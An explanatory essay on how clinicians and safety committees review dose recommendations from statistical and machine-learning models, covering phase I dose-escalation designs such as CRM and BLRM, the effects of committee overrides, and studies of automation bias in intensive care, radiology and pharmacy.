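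Nobody has received oxytocin under this system. Zhu and colleagues estimated its effect by giving more weight to women whose treatment resembled the learned policy. Average blood loss was 321 mL in the records and 115 to 150 mL after weighting. Such a large reduction calls for caution. In theory the weights average 1, but the published formula doesn't ensure this in a given sample, and a search for the lowest weighted blood loss can favour policies that give most women small weights. If the weights averaged 0.4, the estimate would fall from 321 to 128 mL even if oxytocin had no effect on bleeding.

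The method's learned policy also did better than existing practice on new simulated patients, which is a fairer test. But a 2024 study that guided the choice of variables found no association between oxytocin and postpartum haemorrhage when doctors used the drug to speed up labour. That makes it less likely that better-timed doses could more than halve blood loss.

The algorithm is designed only to reduce blood loss. Too much oxytocin can make contractions so frequent that the baby gets too little oxygen, and the doctor's dose range is the main protection against this. The doctor sets the range before seeing the algorithm's advice, instead of approving a finished dose. This might reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. Researchers have tested how doctors respond to dosing advice in intensive care, but Zhu and colleagues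 didn't test their arrangement with doctors.

The proposal has no separate step for rejecting the recommended part. A doctor who wants 3 milliunits when the algorithm recommends the upper part would have to change the range or the threshold. If the doctor instead settles for 4, the records will show agreement, even though 4 was the lowest dose left. Acceptance rates like those reported for CURATE.AI would therefore be even less informative here. Recording the dose the doctor preferred before the algorithm made its recommendation would be more useful.

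Doctors could also review the policy itself. In *Towards Model-informed Precision Dosing with Expert-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Kang, Chiu and colleagues (2021) propose that specialists edit the "if–then" rules a model has learned, and that the model then train again with their corrections. They used the records of 283 dialysis patients who took a drug for anaemia. A single set of readable rules predicted changes in haemoglobin with an average error of 0.53 g/dL, compared with 0.50 for a combination of 100 models that was hard to read. That loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if it lets doctors find a bad rule. Correcting a rule changes the advice for every later patient it covers, so a mistaken edit could do more harm than mistakenly overriding a single dose.

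## What an override does to the trial

When a committee overrides the model, the next cohort takes a different dose from the one it recommended. The statistician then refits the model using the results at that dose, so one override can alter every later recommendation.

A continual reassessment method (CRM) can still fit its model after an override, because the calculation is the same whoever chose the dose. But the fit can be biased if the committee chose the dose based on the patients' characteristics, as when doctors give frail patients lower doses.

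The operating characteristics are more fragile, because the simulations behind them usually assume that everyone follows the recommendation. A committee that often departs from it is running a different design from the one the statisticians tested. Overrides can also trigger other rules. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* (Pallmann, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes an example trial that would stop once 12 patients in a row had taken the same dose. A committee that gave four consecutive cohorts of three the same dose out of caution would trigger that rule.

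### One cautious decision

The invented trial from the first section shows how much a single override can change. After nine patients, there have been no dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) among three at dose 1 and one among six at dose 2. The model estimates a 27% DLT risk at dose 3, close to the 25% target, and recommends that dose. Suppose the committee repeats dose 2 instead.

| DLTs among the next three | Risk at dose 3 if they take dose 3 | Next recommendation | Risk at dose 3 if they repeat dose 2 | Next recommendation |
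|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | Dose 3 | 22% | Dose 3 |
| 1 | 29% | Dose 3 | 34% | Dose 2 |
| 2 | 37% | Dose 2 | 43% | Dose 2 |
| 3 | 46% | Dose 2 | 51% | Dose 1 |

With one DLT, the trial stays at dose 3 if the committee followed the model and at dose 2 if it didn't.

Whether the override helped depends on the true risks, which the committee can't determine from nine patients. If the model's estimates were right, at 14% for dose 2 and 27% for dose 3, the override mostly delayed the trial. The chance that the model recommends dose 3 for the following cohort falls from 82% to 64%. If the original skeleton was right, dose 3 carries a 40% risk. Following the model would then lead to an average of 1.2 DLTs among the three patients, compared with 0.75 at dose 2, and there would be a 65% chance that the model recommended dose 3 again.

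A committee that repeatedly holds the dose well below the recommendation also creates the same gap between given and recommended doses that led to the bad recommendation in the Neuenschwander trial.

### Inside the set, outside it, and adding a dose

An override's effect on the trial also depends on whether the chosen dose was in the admissible set. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a cancer trial that combines niraparib, an approved drug, with the experimental drug M1774. Patients take one of two doses of niraparib and one of five doses of M1774, with M1774 taken either every day or on a schedule with breaks that is about half as intensive. The goal is to find one of these 20 possible regimens with a DLT risk between 20% and 35%.

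A regimen is admissible only if there is less than a 25% probability that its DLT risk exceeds 35%. Each escalation can change only one thing and can't more than double the dose of M1774. After a cohort with a DLT, the committee can't raise the dose of niraparib or the average weekly amount of M1774.

The first three patients take 200 mg of niraparib and 90 mg of M1774 every day. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the model recommends 130 mg of M1774 every day. The committee could instead choose 180 mg with breaks and stay within the set, but 180 mg every day would be outside it.

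A committee can also choose a regimen outside the set without escalating. If one of the first three patients has a DLT, the set no longer includes the starting regimen, even though a rate of one in three is within the trial's target range. The team intended this and rejected any model settings that would have kept the starting regimen in the set. Treating three more patients at that regimen would therefore break a rule the committee had helped to write.

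If clinicians choose another dose from the set the model permits, the limit on overdosing still applies, though it is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Patients lose that protection if the dose is outside the set, and the simulations don't cover what happens next.

Sometimes the right dose is not among the planned doses. In the first human trial of futibatinib, a cancer drug, a protocol amendment dated 15 May 2017 added a dose of 20 mg a day between the 16 mg and 24 mg doses. *Hybrid Non-informative and Informative Prior Model-assisted Designs for Mid-trial Dose Insertion* (Yamada, Sunami and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of nine patients had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) at 24 mg and none of five did at 20 mg. The added dose became the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and the recommended dose for phase II.

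With so few patients, there was a 23% chance that all three DLTs would occur among the nine patients at 24 mg even if the two doses carried the same risk. But without the amendment, the team would have had to choose between 16 mg and 24 mg, where a third of patients had DLTs.

Adding a dose changes the design more than an ordinary override does, unless the team simulated the addition beforehand. A Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) can estimate the new dose's risk immediately because it uses the actual amounts of drug. With a CRM that uses a power curve, the team must choose a skeleton value for the new dose after seeing some of the results.

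The skeleton value given to an added dose can decide which dose the model recommends. Suppose the team in the invented trial adds a dose between doses 2 and 3 after the first six patients, when the estimated risk for dose 2 is 22%. If the team gives the new dose a skeleton value of 30%, the model estimates its risk at 27% and recommends it, because 27% is closer than 22% to the 25% target. If the team picks 32%, the estimate is 29% and the model recommends dose 2.

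Interval designs such as the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) have no curve, so an added dose starts with no information. Yamada and colleagues propose fitting a BLRM once, just before the team adds the dose, and turning its estimate into a number of imaginary patients:

imaginary patients = estimate × (1 − estimate) / variance − 1

An estimated DLT rate of 25% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points carries as much information as data from about 12 patients. The method reduces this number so that the imaginary patients don't outweigh the real ones. Halving it leaves six imaginary patients with 1.5 DLTs. If five real patients then have no DLTs, the combined estimate is 1.5 out of 11, or 14%, compared with zero from the real patients alone.

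Teams can also plan for adding doses. The statistical plan for a trial of glasdegib, another cancer drug, allowed an extra dose of 80 mg and one below the planned minimum, such as 25 mg. The investigators added only the 25 mg dose, to study what the drug did in the body at that level. Yamada and colleagues note that in real trials, added doses may be chosen ad hoc.

### The M1774 and niraparib simulation

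Mozgunov and colleagues told everyone involved that the model's recommendation was not binding, and said so in the protocol. They then simulated what would happen if the committee overrode the recommendation.

The schedules have no natural order of risk, so their model has to consider several possible orders. The clinicians, for example, thought 60 mg of M1774 every day was equally likely to be more or less risky than 130 mg with breaks. The statisticians proposed 14 complete rankings of the regimens, and the clinicians kept the ten they found plausible. The team then gave each ranking a prior probability. After each cohort, the model fits a one-parameter curve to every ranking and bases its recommendation on the ranking with the most support.

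The team wrote 20 scenarios, ranging from one where the highest regimen was best to one where the lowest was. Clinicians reviewed them for plausibility. For each scenario, the team simulated 2,000 trials of up to 48 patients each, in cohorts of three.

In one version, every cohort took the recommended regimen. In the other, the computer drew a regimen at random from the admissible set, favouring those with estimated risks near the middle of the target range. Each regimen's chance of being picked was inversely proportional to a penalty for missing that range. If three admissible regimens had penalties of 1, 2 and 4, for example, the computer would pick them 57%, 29% and 14% of the time.

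Mozgunov and colleagues ran both versions with their own design and with a variant that averages over all ten rankings. The table shows averages over the 20 scenarios. The best regimen has the risk closest to 27.5%, an acceptable one has a risk of 20% to 35%, and any regimen above 35% is too toxic.

| Design | Choice of regimen | Chose the best | Chose an acceptable one | Chose one that was too toxic | Patients with DLTs |
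|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely ranking | Always the recommendation | 39% | 68% | 21% | 28% |
| Most likely ranking | Any admissible regimen | 36% | 68% | 18% | 28% |
| Average of rankings | Always the recommendation | 34% | 70% | 15% | 29% |
| Average of rankings | Any admissible regimen | 32% | 66% | 11% | 25% |

In simulations of the trial's own design, free choice made trials slightly less likely, on average, to find the best regimen and slightly less likely to end on one that was too toxic. It lowered the chance of finding the best regimen in 14 scenarios and raised it in four. It lowered the chance of selecting a too-toxic regimen in 15 scenarios and raised it in two. With or without free choice, the design did far better than a 3+3 rule, which chose an acceptable regimen in 47% of trials and one that was too toxic in 31%, although the 3+3 trials used far fewer patients.

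Mozgunov and colleagues explain that choosing at random could make the result safer because it made the trial explore more regimens. The clearest case is a scenario where the best regimen combined the highest dose of M1774 with the *lower* dose of niraparib. The clinicians had been fairly sure that niraparib would cause most of the toxicity, so the model gave little weight to rankings close to this scenario. Trials that always followed the recommendation ended on a too-toxic regimen 33% of the time, compared with 19% under free choice. Even with free choice, trials found the best regimen only 11% of the time.

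The extra safety came with more underdosing, which the table doesn't show directly. The share of trials that either chose a regimen that was too weak or stopped without choosing one rose from about 11% to 14% with the trial's own design, and from 15% to 23% with the averaging design. The number that stopped early hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from trials that chose too weak a regimen.

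The simulated committee also had no information that the model lacked. It couldn't see that several patients were vomiting, so the simulation leaves out the main reason for having a committee. Real reviewers may also lean towards lower doses in cohort after cohort, which could do more damage than the simulated committee's random choices, which partly cancel out. The simulation does show that a committee can depart from this model's recommendations fairly often, within the safety limits and for no good reason, without ruining the trial.

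### When a model needs correcting

Iasonos and Wages argue that a well-tuned CRM has "no need for ad-hoc rules" to correct its recommendations. The best argument for this view is that the model already accounts for the toxicities observed in the trial. If two DLTs in the latest cohort alarm a committee, they have already raised the model's risk estimates, which also reflect the results from every earlier patient. A committee that lowers the dose further for the same reason counts those two patients twice.

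The clinicians have also had input into the design. Iasonos and Wages describe the method as flexible in how the team sets its parameters but rigid once they are set. They want teams to calibrate the prior so that the trial can follow the model's recommendations. On this view, an override replaces a design the team has tested with an untested one.

van Werkhoven and colleagues take the opposite position, that the recommended dose should "never be followed blindly", since simulations can't cover every event and new evidence about the drug may arrive from outside the trial. They even advise teams applying for grants to explain that the model won't make dose decisions alone. Mozgunov and colleagues likewise expect their committee to consider what caused each DLT, which the model ignores.

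Much of this disagreement disappears once the committee gives its reason. If it refuses a dose because the drug has just killed someone in another trial, it isn't counting any data twice. The double-counting argument applies only when the committee is reacting to the DLT counts, and it is a good argument as long as the model is sound.

The Neuenschwander team reacted only to DLT counts, and it was right to react because its model was unsound. When a committee cannot reconcile the DLT data with the recommendation, replacing the model, as that team did, seems better than refusing a single dose, because a faulty curve will keep producing faulty recommendations after the first override.

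### The record of 53 trials

Evidence from completed trials is more reassuring than the arguments might suggest. Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, reviewed 53 phase I cancer trials published between January 2003 and September 2013 that used the CRM or a related design. On average, 18% of patients had a DLT, lower than in previous reports. Among patients given doses above the MTD, the average was 36%. On average, 74% of patients in a trial took the MTD or a dose one level away.

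Iasonos and Wages report that 41% of patients took a dose below the MTD and 19%, or about five per trial, took a dose above it. The target DLT rate averaged 26%, and fewer patients than that had DLTs.

Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude that the review confirms the safety of model-guided designs, and the DLT rate supports this conclusion. The 74% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the MTD is the dose each trial selected. If a trial treated most of its patients at the wrong dose and then declared it the MTD, those patients would still count as well placed. The trials also tested only five doses on average. Spreading patients evenly over five doses would put 60% of them within one level of the MTD if the MTD was the middle dose, and 40% if it was the highest or lowest.

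The averages combine cohorts that took the recommended dose with any that didn't, so they can't show how often people departed from the model or whether doing so helped. Cautious committees could explain why the DLT rate was 8 points below the target, but so could low starting doses, rules against skipping levels, and the escalation with overdose control used in 12 of the 53 trials. The review is therefore evidence for models, protocol rules and people working together.

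Iasonos and Wages count three of the 53 trials as problematic, and only the Neuenschwander team rejected its model's recommendation before any patient took the dose. Three in 53 is a low rate, but a trial that settled on too weak a dose without anyone noticing would probably not have been counted.

### The quercetin trial

Clinicians also depart from designs that don't use a model. Pallmann and colleagues re-examine a phase I trial of quercetin, a plant compound, in 52 patients with advanced cancer. The investigators tested nine doses from 60 to 1,700 mg/m² and accepted a 20% risk of kidney toxicity. They used a form of the 3+3 rule but broke it several times.

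| Results | Next decision |
|---|---|
| A DLT in cohort 7 at 945 mg/m² | Raised the dose to 1,400 |
| DLTs in both cohorts 10 and 11 at 1,400 | Stayed at 1,400 for cohort 12 |
| No DLTs in cohort 12 at 1,400 | Lowered the dose to 945 |
| A DLT in cohort 17 at 630 | Raised the dose to 945 |

Cohort 12 also had four patients instead of three, and each of the last three cohorts had two. The departures went in both directions, and some may have been sensible. Lowering the dose after cohort 12, for instance, makes sense if the investigators were still worried about the DLTs in the two cohorts before it. But two decisions gave patients a higher dose immediately after a DLT, which is the kind of mistake people expect a committee to prevent.

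Pallmann and colleagues point out that the 3+3 rule gives no useful guidance after such departures, whereas a model can accommodate cohorts of any size and recommendations that clinicians have overruled. This flexibility helps in estimating the MTD more than it protects patients. The model-based trial that Pallmann and colleagues design as an alternative forbids raising the dose after a DLT in the current cohort, so the same two escalations would have broken its rules as well.

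### Why overrides are hard to count

To judge how well review works, we would want to know how often committees override the model, in which direction, and with what result. But many published trial reports leave out even the sequence of doses. In *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked at 102 phase I trials published in three cancer journals between January 2017 and May 2018, and had to exclude 57 because they gave only the total number of patients at each dose.

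Park and colleagues counted a different kind of departure, changes in cohort size. In the remaining 45 trials, 85 of 331 cohorts (26%) had more or fewer patients than planned, and only ten trials kept to the plan throughout. None reported how or why the changes happened. These trials show that unexplained departures from the protocol are common, but not how people treat a model's recommendations, because almost all of them used the 3+3 rule or a variation of it.

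Park and colleagues also simulated the effect of such changes on trials of 30 patients with five doses. With a 30% target, the CRM found the MTD 0.9 percentage points less often and BOIN 0.8 points less often. The results were similar when half of all cohorts had the wrong size. When the size of a cohort depended on whether patients had DLTs, accuracy changed by less than half a point on average. These results are reassuring for investigators who lose a patient halfway through a cohort, but they don't apply to overrides, because in these simulations every dose was still the one the design recommended.

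To count overrides, a reader needs the model's recommendation at each step as well as the sequence of doses given. A statistician can sometimes reconstruct the recommendations by rerunning the model, as Oron and Hoff did for the prostate cancer trial of imatinib and docetaxel, but only if the report describes the design in enough detail. Acceptance rates like those for CURATE.AI help somewhat, although they come from a different kind of dosing and give little information about the refusals.

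CONSORT-DEFINE recently extended CONSORT, the usual standard for reporting randomised trials, to early dose-finding trials. Rekowski, Guo and colleagues (2025) set out its 21 new and 19 modified items in *CONSORT-DEFINE explanation and elaboration*, aiming to close basic gaps in published reports. About 30% of these reports didn't state the trial's objectives, and only about 20% justified the starting dose.

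Authors who can't fit the recommended details into the main paper may summarise them and point to a protocol or supplementary file. Either would be a natural place for a table of each cohort's recommended dose, the dose given and the reason for any difference. A well-run trial should already have most of this material. Van Werkhoven and colleagues recommend that statisticians archive the data, computer code and results of each dose calculation for reviewers and regulators to inspect.

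### The dose nobody took

Even a complete record of overrides would not show what would have happened at the refused dose. The ssHHT investigators' refusal of the 6 mg dose looks right only because of estimates from the same curve they had doubted.

Good results after an override can be misleading, especially when the committee has lowered the dose. Suppose the model recommends a dose whose true risk is exactly the 25% target, and the committee gives three patients a dose with a 10% risk instead. There is a 73% chance that none of them has a DLT. The committee will probably conclude that its caution was justified, even though the recommended dose was on target. It is less likely to notice that the patients may have had too little of the drug to help them and that the trial produced less information about the target dose.

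The committee sometimes gets a partial answer when it refuses a dose and accepts it a few cohorts later, but by then it knows more about the drug and the patients are different. Randomising cohorts between the model's choice and the committee's whenever both are admissible would be a cleaner test. The M1774 simulation suggests that this might not harm accuracy much. However, if the refused doses carried a 40% risk of DLTs and the committee's doses 20%, a conventional comparison would need about 80 patients on each side, or more than 50 disputed cohorts of three. That is far more than any one phase I trial could supply.

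Without such a test, the number of overrides is weak evidence of their quality. In a hypothetical example, 10% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers reject 70% of the wrong ones and 15% of the sound ones.

- They correctly reject 70 of the 100 wrong recommendations.
- They mistakenly reject 135 of the 900 sound ones.

Only 70 of the 205 overrides, about a third, are correct. The reviewers are far more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a sound one, but sound ones are so much more common that most overrides are mistakes, and the share that are mistakes grows as the model improves.

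| Recommendations that are wrong | Overrides per 1,000 | Correct overrides | Share of overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 161 | 14 | 9% |
| 5% | 178 | 35 | 20% |
| 10% | 205 | 70 | 34% |
| 30% | 315 | 210 | 67% |

Review can be worthwhile even when two thirds of overrides are mistakes. It reduces the share of wrong recommendations from 10% before review to about 4% among those the reviewers accept. There are nearly two mistaken overrides for each correct one, so review does more good than harm if a correct override prevents at least twice as much harm as a mistaken one causes. That is plausible when correct overrides prevent severe overdoses and mistaken ones only delay the trial by a cohort, but less so if mistaken ones leave dying patients on a dose too weak to help. This calculation assumes that reviewers always replace a wrong dose with a better one.

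An outsider couldn't work any of this out from the count of 205 overrides alone. A committee that rejected recommendations at random could produce the same count, and only about 21 of its overrides would be correct.

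## Whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers refuse, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound ones they refuse. Researchers cannot measure either rate in a real trial, because nobody sees what would have happened at a refused dose. Instead, they show doctors a mixture of sound advice and advice the researchers know to be wrong. Most of these experiments have been in intensive care, pharmacy and medical imaging, so their results are only indirect evidence about phase I trials.

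The override rate mixes the two:

override rate = share wrong × detection rate + share sound × false rejection rate

A high override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are vigilant or making mistakes. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a committee that overrides 20% of all recommendations may have rejected all of the wrong ones or none of them.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

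In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested how doctors review doses in a realistic setting. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for each one. The doctor then saw an AI system's recommended doses and could revise their own. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

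The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Four were safe, and two were dangerously high or low. The first was always safe, to build some trust. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient who had leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because they treat the 76 unsafe cases as independent even though each doctor contributed two.

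About 59% of the refusals were correct. That share would have fallen to 24% if only 10% of the recommendations had been unsafe and the reviewers' refusal rates for safe and unsafe recommendations had not changed.

Reviewers may well do worse than 83% in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they chose extreme doses, which are easier to spot. The doctors were also under no time pressure and treated sepsis often enough to have a usual dose in mind, yet they still let about one in six of the extreme doses through.

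Eye-tracking gives some idea of how doctors noticed unsafe advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the 19 doctors whose gaze the equipment could follow. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not clearly look more often at the explanations beside the advice, though 19 doctors were too few to rule out a difference. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often. They probably noticed that the dose was far from the one they would have chosen, without working out what had gone wrong.

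### Doctors who accept part of the advice

A doctor can refuse a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. In the simulation, doctors committed to a dose before seeing the advice, then changed their prescription in 46% of cases. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. But the unsafe doses were further from the doctors' own, and as a share of that gap, the movement did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

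*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much AI advice changed the doses that 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a screen. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that learned sepsis dosing from the records of about 17,000 patients. Doctors who saw its recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed changed the dose by 70 ml an hour, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the experiment did not test whether doctors can tell good advice from bad.

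In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating patients for whom the AI Clinician's advice differed from usual practice. Seven ignored the advice throughout, and two always followed at least part of it. Three followed it in full when they were unsure and otherwise ignored it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or agreeing with the treatment but delaying it.

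Counting only full acceptances would have missed most of this influence. The clinicians matched the AI's choice in 42% of cases when they saw its advice, not much more than the 33% when they didn't. But their agreement with the choice most senior doctors made on their own fell from 63% to 50%, though that drop could be chance in so small a study. The ssHHT investigators also in effect negotiated when they gave 3 mg instead of the recommended 6 mg.

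In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether negotiating leads to better decisions. They gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing AI advice. The advice came from a real model that did well on average but poorly in complex cases like these.

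| How the treatment was chosen | Share of choices with the experts' top rating |
|---|---|
| Always following the model's recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians who saw the recommendation | 56.3% |

The difference between physicians with and without the recommendation could be due to chance. But although the recommendation was worse than the physicians' own judgement, those who saw it still performed better than the recommendation alone.

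With advice, physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without it. The increase was similar for good and poor advice, so they were not spotting and refusing the poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they seemed to move more often to a neighbouring treatment, one step away in either fluid or vasopressor dose. Those neighbours were far more likely to have the top rating than treatments further away.

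A safety review committee that goes one dose level below the recommendation does something similar. If the recommendation is one level too high, the compromise corrects the error even if nobody has understood it, but it fails when the error is larger. In the Neuenschwander trial, one level below the recommended 40 mg was 30 mg, still above the dose at which both patients had just had dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs).

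### Automation bias

Automation bias, the undue acceptance of a machine's advice, can be much stronger than in the sepsis studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

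These rates are far below the 83% in the sepsis simulation, possibly because the planted doses there were extreme, while a wrong reading of an image can look plausible. Another possible explanation is that the sepsis doctors had chosen a dose before seeing the advice. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each explanation matters. If the size of the error matters most, a dose-finding committee would find it hard to notice that a model had estimated a 40% risk as 25%.

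A medication experiment found a much smaller effect. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to check whether the pills in a photographed bottle matched a reference picture. Working alone, the pharmacists caught 81.2% of the wrongly filled bottles. When an AI system that did not show its confidence wrongly approved a bottle, they still caught 76.7%. Being able to compare the two pictures themselves probably protected them from the AI's errors, but a committee has no such reference for a new drug's true DLT rate.

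Wrong advice from the same system also led pharmacists to reject 18.8% of correctly filled bottles, compared with 5.4% without AI.

People can also become too distrustful. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes algorithmic aversion, in which users lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms people. A committee that has seen a model propose an absurd jump in dose may refuse sound recommendations for the rest of the trial.

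### What drug alerts show about attention

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and unusual doses. Doctors override a warning when they go ahead despite it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these overrides. Across these studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings, and reviewers who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

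Clinicians probably override a larger share of alerts when they see more of them. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, including those for outpatients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied US primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts they saw. The settings and types of alert also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume. Pharmacists or doctors checked a sample of the US overrides and found 68.2% appropriate, even though the sample came from the doctors who overrode most often, so the overrides were probably not careless as a group.

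Making an alert harder to dismiss doesn't necessarily make doctors obey it. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors who wanted to override a serious interaction alert had to call a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports 170 separate alerts in a year, after merging repeats, of which doctors overrode 65.3%. The researchers found no reported harm from the overridden interactions, so many of the overrides may have been sound.

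A phase I committee usually gets one recommendation every few weeks, so it is unlikely to suffer from this kind of alert fatigue. A milder version could still occur if every report that comes with a recommendation carries the same warning about wide uncertainty, because members may have stopped reading the warning by the time it matters.

### Whether reviewers understand the model

Love, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials*, asked clinicians, statisticians and trial managers what kept them from using model-based designs. Of the 200 people they approached, 79 replied. The most common barrier was lack of training (57%), followed by chief investigators' preference for the 3+3 rule (53%). The respondents were probably more familiar with these models than most people who run phase I trials, because many had signed up for a workshop on dose-finding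 or already led early-phase trials.

The survey covered barriers to using the models but did not test whether anyone could spot a wrong recommendation. Love and colleagues add, from their own experience, that clinicians worry they cannot overrule the model. A reviewer who believes this has little reason to look for errors.

If a design can never leave a low dose, reviewers may notice only by rerunning the model with hypothetical results. On most committees, the statistician is the one who can do this, and a statistician who also designed the model is checking their own work.

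The way a report presents the results can help or mislead the other members. Love and colleagues give an example of a chart that colours safe doses green and unsafe ones red. This makes the overdose limit easy to follow, but a dose barely inside the limit gets the same green as one far below it. A member who looks only at the colours can't see how close a dose is to the limit, which might have prompted a question.

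### From one doctor to a committee

A committee has more time than the people in these experiments. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis study took a median of 106 seconds per case. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure strengthened the influence of AI advice on participants' final judgements. That suggests committees should do better, although the advice influenced judgements whether or not the system was accurate.

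A committee also has several members. The next table shows how much this could help if three reviewers each had the rates from the sepsis simulation and judged independently.

| Rule for refusing a recommendation | Wrong ones refused | Sound ones refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 83% | 29% |
| Any of the three can refuse | 99.5% | 64% |
| At least two must refuse | 92% | 20% |
| All three must refuse | 57% | 2% |

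A majority vote catches more wrong recommendations and refuses fewer sound ones than a single reviewer does. Letting any member block a recommendation catches nearly every wrong one but also refuses most of the sound ones. Requiring all members to agree before blocking accepts nearly every sound recommendation but misses most of the wrong ones. A committee that talks until everyone agrees may be closer to either of those extremes than to a majority vote, depending on what happens when the members can't agree.

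The benefit of having several committee members review a dose depends on their making different mistakes, but they all read the same report. If a treating doctor has blamed the cancer for a side effect that the drug caused, every member sees the same wrong DLT count.

Members may also defer to each other. In the sepsis simulation, the nurse followed a script to try to talk each doctor out of their decision about one unsafe recommendation. Of the 38 doctors, 36 didn't change their minds, but two junior doctors went from stopping the dose to accepting it. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Asking for help is easy on a committee, but a junior member who hears the chair's view first may never give their own. A surgical resident in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in emergencies, described a similar fear of going against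 the AI, because they assumed its makers had trained it on the best standard of care.

Phase I reviewers also have no usual dose to compare a new drug's recommended dose with, and extra time doesn't change that. An intensive care doctor knows roughly how much vasopressor a patient needs, so an extreme dose stands out. A phase I committee has to rely on animal data, similar drugs and a few patients' results, most of which the team may already have used to build the model.

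Researchers could test committees directly, without putting patients at risk, by giving them records from past trials with some faulty recommendations planted among sound ones. The Neuenschwander data would provide an obvious error, and a model with an overconfident prior would provide a subtle one. If the true detection rate were around 80%, researchers would need about 60 mock committees, each reviewing one planted error, to measure it to within 10 percentage points.

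### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who choose a dose before they see the model's can compare it with their own. The doctors in the sepsis simulation did this and caught most of the unsafe doses. But all 38 followed the same procedure, so the study can't show that choosing first helped. The doctors still revised their doses in almost half of the cases, so choosing first didn't remove the advice's influence.

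Recording each reviewer's first choice of dose is useful because it shows how much the model's recommendation changed that choice. In a phase I trial, each committee member could write down a dose after reading the side-effect reports but before the statistician presents the model's results.

This is harder if the committee has already studied the dose transition pathways, because members then know what the model will recommend as soon as they know the DLT count. The team could avoid this problem by asking clinicians for their preferred dose on each pathway before showing them the model's choices.

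### Displaying uncertainty and explanations

Lester and colleagues tested uncertainty displays by giving half of the pharmacists in their study a chart of the AI's predicted probabilities. The table shows how often each group went against the AI's advice.

| AI's advice | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong: approve a misfilled bottle | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong: reject a correct bottle | 81.2% | 86.2% |
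| Sound: approve a correct bottle | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Sound: reject a misfilled bottle | 8.2% | 3.9% |

The display seems to have helped pharmacists resist wrong advice, but it also made them reject more correctly filled bottles that the AI had approved. Overall, they made the right decision 93.1% of the time with the display and 94.2% without it. The evidence is weakest for the most important case, misfilled bottles that the AI approved, because each pharmacist saw only two of them. The percentages for that case represent 25 and 23 catches out of 30.

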